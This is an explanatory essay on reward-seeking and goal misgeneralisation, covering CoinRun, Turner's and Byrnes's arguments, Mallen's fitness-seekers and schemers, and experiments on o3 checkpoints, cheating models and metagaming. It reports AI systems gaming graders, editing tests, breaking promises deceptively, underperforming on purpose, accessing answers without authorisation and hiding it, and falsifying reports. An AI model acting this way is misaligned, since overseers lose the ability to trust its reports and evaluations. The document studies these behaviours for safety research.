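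Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies, which kill it on contact, to reach a single coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so the agent can train on a huge variety of them and cannot succeed by memorising moves. The agent receives a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward, which is exactly right if the designers want it to collect the coin.

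Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin in its usual place, then tested them, without further training, on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agents still jumped the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. In training, going right had always led to the coin, so an agent that had learned to go right scored as well as one that had learned to fetch the coin.

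An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so the raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a program that switched at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's skill at staying alive could explain all of this small difference.

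The failure depended heavily on the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of them, the agents became much better at going for the coin. The reward function was the same, but in a few levels agents with different goals would now get different scores.

It is hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape. The researchers expect agents to learn substitutes that are easier to recognise than the intended goal, or that come up more often. A single agent can also have more than one goal. In the CoinRun agent, the actor, which chose its moves, had learned to move in a particular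 direction, while the critic, which estimated future reward, had learned to assign high value to a location.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation in a way that applies to any learning system. Under this definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

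The capability condition excludes agents that can no longer act competently. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always went in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully, collecting repeated penalties and scoring worse than an agent that did nothing would have.

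This agent's observations included its own past rewards. A reward-seeker would have noticed the penalties and tried another order. But in training the expert had always been right, so the agent had never needed to check its rewards and had learned to ignore them.

Language models misgeneralise in less dramatic ways. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks the user for two unknown values and then evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was. Every example it had seen was consistent with asking at least one question. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* likewise describes models that exploit hidden correlations in their training environment even though the reward function is correct.

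### Reward as one of the goals that fit

As with Carlsmith's gold coins, several goals would lead an agent to earn full reward in CoinRun training, including getting the coin, reaching the end of the level and moving right. Getting reward is another, since an agent that wanted reward and understood the game would have fetched the coin every time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that reward tampering, in which an agent alters the process that produces its reward, can count as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, this would mean that the designers wanted the agent to get the coin but it learned to want reward, and the two goals would lead to different behaviour once the agent could get reward without the coin.

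Designers can change the levels so that training penalises agents with the other candidate goals. For example, if they move the coin away from the end of the level, agents that run past it will score badly. But no change to the levels can make an agent score badly because it wants a high score, as long as it knows how to get one. If the grader has faults, a reward-seeker even has an advantage over an agent that wants what the designers intended, because the reward-seeker will exploit the faults and the conscientious agent will not.

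Whether the reward was correct and whether the agent tracks its grader are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible:

| | The agent does not track the grader | The agent tracks the grader |
|---|---|---|
| The reward was correct | The CoinRun agent runs past the coin to the end of the level | A student learns her chemistry because a good exam will test it |
| The reward was flawed | The CoastRunners boat circles a lagoon for points | A coding agent hard-codes the test answers, and would stop if it expected a person to read the code |

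The boat and the coding agent both game their specifications, but only the coding agent seeks reward. The student also seeks reward but doesn't game the specification.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

Since reward is only one candidate among many, someone who expects training to produce reward-seekers needs a reason why this goal should win. In 2022 many people thought the reason was obvious: reinforcement learning maximises reward, so its products will try to maximise reward. Turner's essay of that year, which supplied the behavioural test for reward-seeking, attacked this inference. He was writing about policy-gradient methods of the kind that trained the two-action policy, and his argument has four premises:

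1. Reward acts on a network by updating it. It makes the network more likely to repeat the computations that led to the rewarded action.
2. Training therefore strengthens reward-seeking only if the agent is already thinking about reward, and acting on the thought, when the reward arrives.
3. Early in training, agents act on thoughts about other things.
4. By the time an agent understands what reward is, it has other aims, and these give it a reason not to start seeking reward.

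Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot's network while it is processing rubbish and bins, which strengthens the habit of noticing rubbish and putting it away. Later the robot works out that the button causes these updates. It could seize the button and press it, but that would train it to press buttons, and then less rubbish would reach the bin. A robot that cares about putting rubbish away will leave the button alone, much as someone who cares about their family may refuse to try an addictive drug.

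The claims about how updates work support the conclusion that policy-gradient training need not produce a reward-seeker, and the two-action policy confirms it. Turner also drew the stronger conclusion that trained agents will not mainly value reward, though he allowed that they might value it a little. That conclusion depends on what agents think about early in training and what they choose to do once they understand their situation, both of which could differ between systems.

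He considered the reply that training selects for agents with high reward and so must select for agents that want it. He answered that the same argument would also prove false conclusions. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who want food, love and status, and who use contraception. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects for reaching red objects exactly as strongly as for getting reward.

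The essay originally described reward as reinforcing computations that had already taken place, but Turner corrected this in November 2022. An update changes every weight where a change would make the rewarded action more likely, even if that weight played little part in producing the action. Training can therefore build new computations as well as strengthen old ones. A network that has never thought about reward could in principle learn to do so in small steps, although Turner still thinks that updates most easily build on thinking the network already does.

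By 2025 language models were regularly hard-coding test answers, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his essay. He said no, because "reward hacking" covers two different things. A model that hard-codes answers has found an unintended solution to its task. His essay was about agents that pursue the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward with the largest number the computer can store. He predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a system that reliably chooses reward over the task and tries to influence the reward signal.

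The reply works for a model that hard-codes by reflex. But a model that shapes its code to suit its beliefs about the grader, against its designers' wishes, is a reward-seeker on the belief-based definition even if it never touches the reward signal. Turner's prediction could come true even if there were many such models. He acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to tell why a model acted as it did, and that its written reasoning is ambiguous. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may mean only that it wants to do well, may be imitating things it has read about AI, or may want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

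### Agents that learn to track reward

Critics have answered Turner's argument with a variation on the two-action policy. Suppose training has raised the probability of going left to 0.9, and the environment then changes so that only going right earns a reward. The policy with one weight still usually goes left, and at the step size used earlier it needs roughly 130 more turns of training to return to even odds. If training has stopped, it will keep going left 90% of the time.

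Suppose we train a different network with the same policy-gradient method, but give it a memory, show it its past actions and rewards, and switch the better side from time to time. This network can learn to change sides after a few failures, and can still do so once its weights are frozen. Suppose choosing the better side is rewarded 80 per cent of the time and choosing the worse side 20 per cent, and that the odds of a recent switch are 1 to 99. Each failure multiplies those odds by four, so they are 64 to 99 after three failures and 256 to 99 after four. A network that has learned this pattern will try the other side after the fourth failure.

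The training method has no model of the environment and does not search for reward, but the network it produced uses evidence about reward to decide what to do. Turner's observation about the method therefore does not apply to everything the method can create. Whether training creates a network that uses reward this way depends on whether tracking reward helps. The sphere-following agent also saw its rewards but did not use them, because the expert in its training never made a mistake.

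Other agents are designed to plan. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of a game, using a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. Turner does not think reward is its target, because its play depends mostly on the network's learned judgements, which could reflect something else, such as capturing pieces. His critics reply that a deeper search corrects such errors, since it reaches more finished games, where the rules determine the winner. Programs of this type do give up pieces or territory when that makes victory safer. Both sides agree that a system which searched directly for the highest reward would be optimising reward, but they disagree about how much of AlphaZero's play comes from search. Even an unlimited search would only find moves that win at Go under the program's rules, because it covers only positions on the board and not ways to alter the reward number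 stored in the training computer.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, describes an agent that learns a model of the world and a value function, then picks the plan with the highest predicted value. The agent cannot use the real reward function to evaluate imagined futures, so what it wants at any moment is whatever its value function currently rates highly. Byrnes argues that such an agent is generally not planning to maximise reward.

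He distinguishes a weak drive for reward, in which the agent prefers more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, in which it cares about nothing else. He expects the weak kind, partly because learning stops once predictions are accurate. For example, a child finds sweets rewarding and comes to want them. Years later, she learns that certain brain signals accompany the same pleasure. The sweets already predict the reward, so the surprise δ from the earlier formula is zero, and no update gives her a new desire for the brain signals.

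That protection fails when the established goal predicts reward badly. Suppose a coding agent values honest solutions at 0.6, which is what they usually score, and then hard-codes an answer that scores 1.0. That is 0.4 more than it predicted, so learning starts again. In *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?* (2025), Byrnes explains that an agent that explored every possibility would end up with a value function that predicted reward perfectly, and would want nothing but reward. People avoid this partly by refusing to explore, as when someone who does not want to crave cigarettes never smokes one.

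Byrnes wrote the essay as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, since he felt drawn to both sides. The pessimist imagines a machine that gives you a biscuit whenever a wispy cloud passes overhead. You would not come to love clouds, and if you found a way to open the machine, you would take the biscuits. In the optimist's version, a hidden experimenter stimulates your brain's reward system whenever you look at a wispy cloud. You would come to enjoy looking at clouds, and you would not suddenly stop if the experimenter stepped out and explained the setup. The stories differ in whether you can see the source of the reward while you are learning.

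The pessimist also argues that an AI can't avoid its grader's mistakes the way a person can avoid cigarettes. Human labellers make errors throughout training, so the agent will keep meeting cases where the helpful action is not the one rewarded. Byrnes eventually sided with the pessimist about rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and its results, the kind used in nearly all current training, though by a different argument from the ones he started with. His later essay, *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, extends the conclusion to future language models if they get most of their competence from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating text.

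Another objection is that researchers try many training methods and keep those that score highly across many different games and tasks with little computing power. A method might do well by this standard if it tends to produce agents that work out what is being rewarded and pursue it. Turner's example of the red object still applies, since a method can also succeed by producing good habits quickly. But the rewarded object is unlikely to be red in a thousand different tasks, and the more varied the tasks, the fewer goals other than reward will fit them all.

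Turner changed his mind mainly because of an objection to his claim that agents know nothing about reward early in training. The claim was reasonable for a robot that starts with random weights. But a language model has already learned about graders, test suites and reward hacking from text before its reinforcement learning begins. It can reason about what the grader checks in its first episode, and if that reasoning helps it get reward, training will strengthen it. Turner now says he had not understood this in 2022 and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then. He adds that models may have learned a stereotype of clever AIs as reward maximisers and could come to behave that way.

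With that concession, the argument no longer gives much reason to expect language models not to seek reward. Its central point still holds, that we can't deduce an agent's goal from the fact that it was trained with reward. The goal a model learns depends on which thoughts it has when it earns reward and how much each one helps.

### Which motives survive selection

Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a way to work out which thoughts training strengthens. His behavioural selection model of 2025 treats training as a contest between cognitive patterns, meaning anything inside the network that steers its behaviour. A pattern influences the agent's actions, the actions affect the score, and the score determines whether training strengthens the pattern. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that the patterns most likely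 to influence the finished AI system are those that do most, through the agent's actions in training, to cause their own selection.

Mallen identifies three families of motivation that could do this as well as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward.
- Schemers want something else in the long run, usually with power as a means, and try to be selected because it will help them get it.
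- Kludges are mixtures of narrower drives, such as hard-coding test cases and flattering the user, that together happen to produce the behaviour training favours.

At their best, all three behave alike in training. On a programming task with a faulty test, they will all exploit the fault. If a later version of the task has a new kind of fault, the fitness-seeker will look for it, because it wants the score. The kludge has only the tricks that worked before and will probably miss it. The schemer may exploit the new fault or leave it alone, whichever better protects its plans. Mallen compares this to human motives that evolution favoured long ago and that now lead people in different directions, such as a taste for risk, which makes some people entrepreneurs and others criminals.

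The main argument for expecting fitness-seekers is about simplicity, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes it in two steps. The first compares them with kludges, which rely on separate habits for different kinds of task. Training can strengthen a single general goal on every task, but it strengthens each habit only on the kind of task that uses it. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 episodes spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. On each episode, it has a 1 per cent chance of reasoning about the grader and otherwise relies on the habit for that kind of task. If every episode goes well, training strengthens the grader reasoning about 10 times and each habit about 9.9 times. With 1,000 kinds of task, training still strengthens the grader reasoning about 10 times, but each habit only about once.

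In this simple calculation, reward-seeking that starts out ten times rarer needs about ten times as many kinds of task to catch up. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern from a more careful mathematical model, in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate however unlikely it is at the start. Neither calculation shows how common reward-seeking is in a real model before training, or whether training strengthens it as a single pattern across all tasks.

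The second step compares fitness-seekers with schemers. A schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "do well here because it serves my long-term goal, and stop if it no longer does". During training, this reasoning always favors doing well, so the condition never changes the schemer's behavior. Mallen suggests that such unused reasoning may disappear. The schemer would then pursue selection as an end in itself, which would make it a fitness-seeker.

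This second step also counts against reward-seeking wherever the grader is accurate. A reward-seeker has to work out that finishing the task will earn the reward, while an agent that wants to finish the task can skip that reasoning. If training removes unneeded steps, it should remove this one too. The argument favours reward-seeking only when the reward and the task differ often enough that thinking about the grader earns the agent more reward. Better graders would therefore weaken the pressure towards reward-seeking as well as reduce gaming, although Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that a grader with no exploitable gaps is very hard to build.

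Simplicity is also hard to judge. "Get reward" is short in English, but working out what a particular grader will reward may take a network far more computation than following a habit. The maze agent preferred colour to shape, which nobody could have predicted from a description of the task. Mallen also notes that the concept of reward fits many situations badly. For instance, it is unclear what a reward-seeker would want once it completely controlled its own reward, and a capable agent that often thinks about such possibilities may not keep thinking mainly in terms of reward.

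Selection may also stop well short of the best possible behaviour, as it did with the language models that looped over one tile in Boat Race. A reward-seeking pattern could score higher than every alternative and still never appear, if the model never tries it. Developers can also give other motives a better chance, for example through inoculation prompting, where they tell a model during training that gaming the reward is permitted. A model that only wants to follow instructions can then game the grader too, so it need not score lower than a reward-seeker.

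Mallen grants that his model leaves out a good deal, including what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own motives, which he thinks could matter most. It also leaves out anything like culture. Much of what people want comes from other people rather than from their genes, and AI systems that share memories and messages might likewise change one another's aims after training.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a rival account. It proposes that language models first learn from their training text to simulate many different characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, rewarding an answer makes the model more like the sort of character who would have given it. That character could be obsessed with its grader, but it could also be conscientious, or lazy and prone to cutting corners. The two accounts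 can both be partly right, since reward can select among the characters a model has already learned. They differ most over a motive that earns slightly more reward but suits no familiar character. Mallen's account gives that motive an advantage, while on Marks and colleagues' account the model may never adopt it.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* judges that current models' misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. That judgement is about behaviour, and the argument from simplicity can't confirm it, because the three families would look alike in the situations that produce most of the behaviour.

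### The family of fitness-seekers

If training produces fitness-seekers, they may not want reward itself. Several similar goals would lead to equally good performance in training, and Mallen describes the three that matter most. All three are idealised, and he expects real systems to be messier.

A *reward-on-the-episode seeker*, the familiar kind, chooses whatever will raise the reward on its current episode. Mallen uses the term broadly, to include an agent that wants a high score from the reward model, one that wants to do well by the standards of its training, and one that wants a large number in the computer's memory. An episode can be shorter or longer than one conversation. If a model writes code and then gets a separate reward for admitting its mistakes, the writing and the admission are two episodes, so the agent has no reason to protect its code's score while admitting mistakes.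 If several conversations share one reward, they are one episode.

A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the return credited to the action it is now taking. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, so every action has the same return and this agent behaves like a reward-on-the-episode seeker. The two behave differently when different actions receive different credit. Suppose an agent writes a plan and then some code, and the developers add an approval score for the plan that is credited only to the planning. While writing the code, the agent finds that it could secretly improve the plan, which would gain 2 points of approval but lose 1 point on the code. An agent that wanted the highest total would do this, but a return-on-the-action seeker would not, because the approval would be credited to an earlier action and the lost point to the current one.

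A *deployment influence seeker* wants to be the pattern that shapes the AI's behaviour once people are using it, and it will give up reward for this if necessary. Suppose developers honestly offer a model full control of its own training process inside a sealed computer, and the model knows that they will not deploy it if it misbehaves. A reward-on-the-episode seeker that believes them will set its reward to the maximum, because it does not care what happens afterwards. An influence seeker will decline. It may resemble a schemer, but it wants influence for its own sake and typically plans no further ahead than the process that selects it.

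Even ordinary training can favour influence over reward, because a higher return does not always produce a larger update. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, limits how far one update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20 per cent. A probability of 0.10 can rise only to about 0.12, however high the return. Suppose a return of 5 is enough to reach that limit. An agent that wants a high return will prefer a one-in-ten chance of 100, worth 10 on average, to a certain 5. But training strengthens the cautious pattern more, because the certain 5 produces the full update every time and the gamble produces it only one time in ten. Mallen notes that the agent might instead learn to want return only up to a ceiling, which would lead to the same choice.

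He also lists some stranger, related possibilities. Methods such as GRPO could favour an agent that wants to score higher than the other attempts in its group and would sabotage them if it could. Another possible agent sincerely wants to help the user, but training has convinced it that users want whatever earns reward. It would act much like a reward-seeker, but might behave better if somebody persuaded it that the user wanted something else.

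Different kinds of fitness-seeker pose different risks, partly because they behave differently when they think training is over. Some may always act as if they were still in training, however strong the evidence against it. Training tends to favour these, since they never slack off in the mistaken belief that nobody is scoring them. Others may care about reward only as far as they think it is likely. Once such an agent is confident that nobody will score or modify it, it acts on its remaining motives. A slight concern for doing good work or a slight desire for power could then decide what it does, even if that motive never affected its score.

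## Evidence of reward-seeking in language models

When a grader rewards what users want, a model that serves the grader writes the same code as a model that serves users, so observing them on such tasks cannot distinguish them. Cheating doesn't prove that a model seeks reward either. There are at least three reasons a model might earn reward in a way its designers did not intend: it may want the reward, it may be repeating a habit that training strengthened, or it may have misread the task.

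Changing the model's beliefs can help to distinguish these explanations. As with the model that hard-codes test answers, a reward-seeker should change its behaviour when it comes to believe something new about the grader, while a model acting out of habit should carry on as before. A model that has misread the task will stop the behaviour once it understands what its designers want, even if it still believes that the grader rewards it.

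The easiest way to change a model's beliefs is to put a claim in the prompt, and this sometimes works. Højmark and colleagues asked a copy of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved late in training, for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But this approach can fail if the model recognises the test. In another run, a model sided with users against the grader because it reasoned that graders would reward this, so its choice alone would have made it look loyal to users.

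### Opposite beliefs in two copies of a model

To get round this, Højmark and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents in which some claim is true. For each claim, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including style guides, academic papers and transcripts of company meetings. The claims concerned Python style: whether to build a list with a comprehension or a loop, whether to use single or double quotes, and whether a program should catch errors or stop when one occurs. These choices have no correct answer, so a model has little reason of its own to switch. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never showed an AI model following those preferences, because a model trained on such examples could have copied the behaviour regardless of who preferred it.

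The first experiments taught a model one party's preference at a time, and failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that a fictional European regulation required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote them. Behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. A helpful model could likewise infer what users want from what a grader rewards.

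The solution was to teach the model that the grader and users have opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. If the first copy writes comprehensions while remembering that users prefer loops, it can't be doing so to please users. The simplest measure of the grader's influence is R₁ − R₂, where R₁ is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy and R₂ is the rate in the second.

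That difference is misleading when a model uses a feature nearly always or almost never, because the rate has little room to move. For their main coding results, Højmark and colleagues therefore use the gap in log-odds:

Δ = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A rise from 50 to 60 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.5, which is 0.41 on this scale. A rise from 98 to 99 per cent roughly doubles the odds, from 49:1 to 99:1, which is 0.70. A positive Δ means that beliefs about the grader influence the model more than beliefs about the other party. If the documents only made the model more likely to use comprehensions in general, both rates would rise and Δ would stay near zero.

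A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may give both parties equal weight or may not have recalled the documents. In early trials, models answered direct questions about the documents correctly but often failed to use the information while programming. Changes to the training helped, although recall stayed low on some tasks. Højmark and colleagues warn that if the method finds nothing in a new model, this could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the setup did not work.

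### Checking the method on models with known aims

To test the method on models with known aims, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified all three aims. When the documents gave the grader and users conflicting preferences, the two copies of the grader-pleasing model differed by 81 percentage points in how often they used comprehensions.

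The method did less well on three other kinds of coding task, where the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that particular model, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had taken hold least firmly of the three kinds of training. The trained model did lean more towards users than the original. This explanation is reasonable, but the result still makes the check less convincing.

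Training on the documents also changes the model under study. In a separate set of conflicts between the parties, the three models sided with the party they had learned to please 67 to 72 per cent of the time before this training and 37 to 46 per cent afterwards. They still chose that party about three times as often as either rival. If the training also weakens this preference in other models, the method probably understates how much they seek reward. The researchers also acknowledge that their three models learned from fairly few examples and may have picked up only a superficial pattern. Reward-seeking that develops over a long training run could be harder to detect.

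### Reward-seeking over the course of o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a stretch of reinforcement learning that OpenAI ran to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, the leadership and the fictional European law) and both directions. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

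As o3's training went on, beliefs about the grader gained influence over its coding style relative to beliefs about each of the other parties. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which helps rule out some alternative explanations. A later checkpoint might absorb documents better, or reason for longer and so remember more of them, but either should also widen the gap between, say, users and European law. The researchers examined these and several other alternatives and judged none adequate. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on ethical dilemmas and on a set of practice exercises for coding agents.

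The promise task also let them study whether the agent breaks a promise, which matters more than its choice of quotation marks. The agent can finish its coding job only with a particular editing tool, but to get the access rights it needs, it must first promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of the model learned from documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. Another copy learned from documents in which these preferences were swapped. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise and the difference between the two rates, converted to log-odds with the formula above.

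| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern on a task where the agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

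The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it saw any documents, so the 87 per cent figure does not show that a belief about the grader made an honest model dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It then usually kept its promise, although in those documents the leadership wanted the task finished. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting point, probably because both mention honesty and promises so often. Only the difference between the 40 and 24 per cent figures therefore indicates the grader's influence, since neither figure shows how the early checkpoint normally behaved.

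In one transcript from the late checkpoint, the model recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure whether or not the task gets done. It then worked out that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail unless it used the tool. It made the promise and broke it, and its reasoning described this as explicit deception. The model understood what the leadership wanted. It also wasn't acting on a fixed habit, since copies of the same checkpoint with the opposite belief about the grader mostly kept the promise.

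In another, less clear transcript, the late checkpoint remembered that the grader preferred single quotes but not that the leadership preferred double quotes. It could still have been trying to please the leadership if it guessed that the leadership agreed with the grader. The researchers gave the two parties conflicting preferences to rule out this possibility, but that works only when the model recalls both. They chose both transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts do not show how common either case is.

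All of this evidence comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also compares only the parties the researchers thought to include, and a model might care more about something else, such as OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. If the documents about one party were more convincing, that could favour it over the others, though Højmark and colleagues point out that this would not explain a change between checkpoints that were given the same documents.

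### Models that learned to cheat

Another test used two models, based on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Unit tests served as the grader, and both models had learned to edit the test files rather than solve the problems. If editing tests were only a narrow habit, learning it should not make either model more responsive to whether a grader favors list comprehensions.

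The gpt-oss model that cheated followed the grader's preference more than the original model did. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards that preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original to 86 in the version that cheated. The Kimi model's shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. These measurements agree with Redwood's separate impression that the gpt-oss model learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. The documents never mentioned editing test files, the trick that had earned the models reward, so what the models had learned about pleasing graders seems to have applied well beyond that trick.

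It isn't certain that cheating caused the increase. Højmark and colleagues compared each cheating model with its original version, not with one that had done the same amount of reinforcement learning on tasks it could not cheat. Extra practice at satisfying a grader could explain part of the increase. The starting figure of 33 points also matters because it came from a model that nobody had deliberately taught to cheat. Unlike the unfinished o3 checkpoints, gpt-oss-120b is a model that people can download and use.

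### Written and unwritten reasoning about graders

The long texts that reasoning models produce before they answer, called chains of thought, provide another kind of evidence. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined chains of thought from the same part of o3's training for what they call metagaming. This is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt, much as a player in a role-playing game metagames by acting on something the character could not know. In one of their examples, a model given an impossible coding task reasoned about whether hidden tests would detect how it had got around a requirement.

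Metagaming became more common during training, both in tests of ability and in tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The model also searched its working environment for graders. On the task about falsifying reports, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the model wasn't simply reasoning more about everything. In another test, the model learned that a high score on a quiz would prevent its deployment. Over training, it showed more signs of thinking about the evaluation, but not in a version where a low score would prevent deployment. This suggests the model thought about the evaluation mainly when it had something to gain by changing its answers.

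Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that successful reward hacking remained very rare during this part of training. This complicates the argument from the previous section that training favours reward-seeking only when the reward and the task often differ. Thinking about the grader may help a model even when the grader has no fault to exploit, for example by helping it work out what an ambiguous task requires. A model can do this to serve its users.

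The written reasoning is therefore weak evidence about motives. On a survey in which the model could lie to a safety board, it reasoned more about oversight and reward during training, but its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start. Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that we can't read the reason for such actions directly from the chain of thought. Models also act on beliefs they don't write down. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

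Sometimes the text looks more like a misreading of the task. A comment on the forum version of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* describes models that go through "incredible feats of mental gymnastics" to find an interpretation in which the developers wanted the misaligned action. Such a model may believe its interpretation, or it may have chosen the action first.

Safety training had mixed effects on metagaming. The table compares the late checkpoint with the version of o3 that OpenAI deployed.

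| Task | Metagaming: late checkpoint / deployed o3 | Misaligned actions: late checkpoint / deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying reports | 54.9% / 2.7% | 95.2% / 0.7% |
| Doing badly on a quiz on purpose | 23.5% / 54.5% | 1.7% / 10.8% |

On the impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the large fall on the report task meant that the model had come to behave well for good reasons or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. They also found that reasoning about reward increased again when safety-trained models received more training to improve their abilities. In a smaller experiment, *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the deployed o3 scored lower than two other checkpoints, and readers suggested safety training as the reason.

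Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These figures count only metagaming that appeared in what the models wrote.

Researchers at Anthropic examined activity inside its Claude models to look for reasoning that the models had not written down. Højmark and colleagues summarise the results from the system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes about its models. A monitor on Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5's internal representations of easy-to-exploit and hard-to-exploit tasks differed, and the difference grew during training. When the researchers weakened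 the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

The result for Fable 5 shows that the model's representation of the grader had some effect on its behavior, but the model may have used it only to understand the task. To show reward-seeking, the researchers would need to test cases where what the grader rewards conflicts with what the designers want. In their shorter account, Højmark and colleagues likewise describe these findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

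Another case from Anthropic's system cards is harder to explain as an effort to understand the task. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a test, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It knew that the people running the test would object, so it had not misread the task. It also gave up part of its score to avoid detection, which suggests that it wanted a result that would survive inspection more than the highest possible score.

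### Cheating outside the laboratory's own tests

METR (2026) reports in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. Højmark and colleagues cite one example from the evaluation, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

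The cheating was common enough to make the evaluation's main result hard to interpret. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers its test unreliable at the higher figure.

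A high rate of cheating does not show why a model cheats. A model has to adapt somewhat to the task to probe hidden tests, so probing looks less like a fixed habit than always skipping difficult tests. But a model could learn a general habit of probing any tests it finds. We would learn more by convincing the model that the scorer would penalise probing and seeing whether it stopped.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. But Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol was much less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. The newer model may have been less aware of the tests, or aware of them but not saying so.

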